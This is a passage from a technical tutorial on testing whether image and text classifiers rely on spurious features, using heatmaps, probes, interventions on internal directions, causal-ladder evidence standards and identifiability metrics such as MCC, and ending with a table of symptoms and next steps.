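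In a network's later layers, the feature at the bird's position also contains information from its surroundings, because earlier layers have combined neighbouring pixels or patches. All the attention weight can therefore be on the bird's position while the prediction still depends on the water around it.

More careful maps avoid the problem with the weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind SpRAy, divides the model's output into contributions from each pixel. But it cannot separate two features in the same pixels. In Camelyon17 the colour cast covers the cells, so a map that highlights a cell doesn't show whether the model uses the cell's structure or its colour. Maps can also look good only because the chosen images happen not to contain the spurious feature.

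The maps are still useful for deciding what to test. If a map highlights the bird, one can replace the bird and then the background, and compare how much each change affects the prediction.

### Readable but unused

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that tries to predict the spurious attribute from the network's frozen features. Suppose those features are b and g, and the final layer computes 2b + 0g. A probe can predict the background perfectly from g, even though changing g never affects the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list inferring "used by the model" from "decodable" among the common gaps between evidence and claims in research on language models.

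The probe also needs balanced data. If 95% of birds are on their usual background, a probe that uses only features of the bird can still predict the background correctly 95% of the time. On balanced data, accuracy at chance shows that this kind of probe cannot find the spurious attribute, though a more flexible probe might.

Debiasing often leaves the spurious feature readable in the model's representation. Joshi, Pan and He measured this for word overlap and for the irrelevant "!!". They report both accuracy and compression, and compression is higher when the feature is easier to extract.

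| Training | Word overlap: accuracy | Word overlap: compression | "!!": accuracy | "!!": compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 3.5 | 100.0% | 47.6 |
| Balanced by subsampling | 91.5% | 3.6 | 97.7% | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 91.3% | 4.2 | 99.9% | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 88.3% | 3.9 | 100.0% | 48.5 |

Measured by compression, word overlap became slightly easier to extract after every debiasing method. This is not a failure, because word overlap is a necessary feature. Only subsampling made the "!!" much harder to extract, and a probe could still detect it with 97.7% accuracy, so accuracy alone would have missed most of that change.

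Unused information about the spurious feature may be harmless until someone changes the model. But if the last layer is retrained on data with the old correlation, the new layer can start using that information again. So if a probe can still predict the spurious feature, that is a reason to repeat the other tests after every update.

### Intervening on internal features

To test whether the model uses the information a probe can decode, researchers can change the features and observe the output. They usually delete a direction, move the activations along it, or replace some activations with those from another image. Any damage to the features may change predictions, so deleting random directions of the same size provides a baseline.

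If deleting the background direction changes the predictions more than deleting random directions does, the background direction affects the output on the tested images, but background information may also reach the output by other routes. Suppose a network predicts "landbird" whenever either of two units detects land. Deleting either unit alone doesn't change the prediction, because the other still detects land, so testing the units separately would suggest that the network uses neither.

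Testing a model along the direction that training has already suppressed is weak evidence that the spurious feature is gone. P-ClArC gives every image the same value along its direction, so moving an image along that direction before the projection cannot change the output. Yet its worst-group accuracy on the asymmetric smiling data was 14.3%. The direction was estimated from very few exceptions and may have been inaccurate, or the watermark may also have been present in other directions. The same caution applies to a model trained with RR-ClArC's penalty. Estimating a new direction from new images gives a fairer test.

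### What kind of evidence a claim needs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues sort such evidence using Pearl's *causal ladder*, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The researchers classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That count depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

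For a model that supposedly ignores backgrounds, the distinctions look like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The features contain information about the background | A probe on balanced data |
| The background affects predictions | Swapped backgrounds, with pasting onto the usual kind as a control |
| This internal direction contributes to the effect | Changes along the direction, compared with random directions |
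| The effect has no other route | Joint deletions that rule out the alternatives |
| This bird would have been classified correctly on land | A model of what else would differ in that photograph |
| The model will ignore backgrounds in new places | Tests in such places, or a justified assumption that the effect carries over |

The claim about a single bird is partly easy to check, because anyone can run the same network on an edited image. It is harder to know what the photograph would have looked like on land, where the light and the bird's posture might also differ.

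### When metrics of identifiability mislead

Some methods claim more than robust predictions, namely that they have recovered the hidden factors behind the data. Researchers test this on synthetic data, where they know the true factors, and summarize the result in one number. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, constructed representations by hand, so that they knew in advance what each metric ought to report. They concentrate on three:

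- The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) matches each true factor with one learned coordinate and averages the correlations.
- R² measures how well a regression on all the coordinates predicts the factors.
- DCI-D measures whether each coordinate is important for only one factor.

All three metrics failed in at least one common setting. The most relevant failure here is MCC's false positives when the true factors are correlated. Suppose one coordinate is 3 × bird + 2 × background and the other is 2 × bird + 3 × background, so neither separates the two. If bird and background are independent, MCC is 0.83. If they agree in 95% of images, their correlation is 0.9 and MCC rises to 0.98, although the representation mixes them exactly as before. DCI-D gives false negatives, scoring near zero for mixed representations that preserve all the information.

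The number of coordinates also affects the scores. For a mixed representation, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as more coordinates shared the information about each factor, even though all of it was still recoverable. MCC stays at 1 when a representation keeps one factor perfectly and loses the other nine, because it scores only matched pairs.

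Pure noise can get a high MCC in small samples. One random representation scored 0.83 with half as many coordinates as examples. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues consider MCC unreliable when the ratio of coordinates to examples exceeds about 0.1. But they also derive that the score for noise grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n) for m coordinates and n examples. At the same ratio of 0.5, this gives 0.57 for 5 coordinates and 10 examples but 0.11 for 500 and 1,000, so the ratio alone is a poor guide. It is safer to compute MCC on random features of the same size, as they recommend.

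R² was the most robust of the three, but it gives a perfect score to any invertible linear mixture of the factors. A high R² can therefore show that a representation encodes the bird, but not that it separates the bird from the background. One could also measure how well the supposedly causal block predicts the background, but only on balanced data, because with a correlation of 0.9, even a block that encodes only the bird predicts the background with an R² of 0.81.

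### Symptoms and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy rises while worst-group accuracy falls | The validation data contain the same correlation as the training data, so selection rewards the shortcut | Label some conflicting images and select again |
| Rare-group accuracy is high in validation but low in testing | Too few rare images for the number of settings tried | Collect more rare images, or compare fewer settings |
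| The rare group improves but a common group becomes the worst | Too much weight on the suspected exceptions, or many wrong labels among them | Lower the weight and inspect those images |
| Retraining the last layer changes almost nothing | The network already fits the retraining images | Use images it has not seen |
| The heatmap covers the object, but swapping the background changes predictions | Features at the object's position contain background information | Trust the swap, and try cropping or masking the background |
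| Pasting onto any background lowers accuracy | Editing artefacts | Compare different backgrounds of the same kind |
| A probe finds the background, but swaps have no effect | The information is present but unused | Keep the model, and repeat the swaps after any retraining |
| Deleting a direction has no effect, but swaps do | The model uses other directions, or the estimated direction is wrong | Estimate it again from new images, and delete several directions together |
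| MCC is high, but swaps change predictions | Correlated factors or too few examples inflate the metric | Recompute it on balanced data and compare it with random features |
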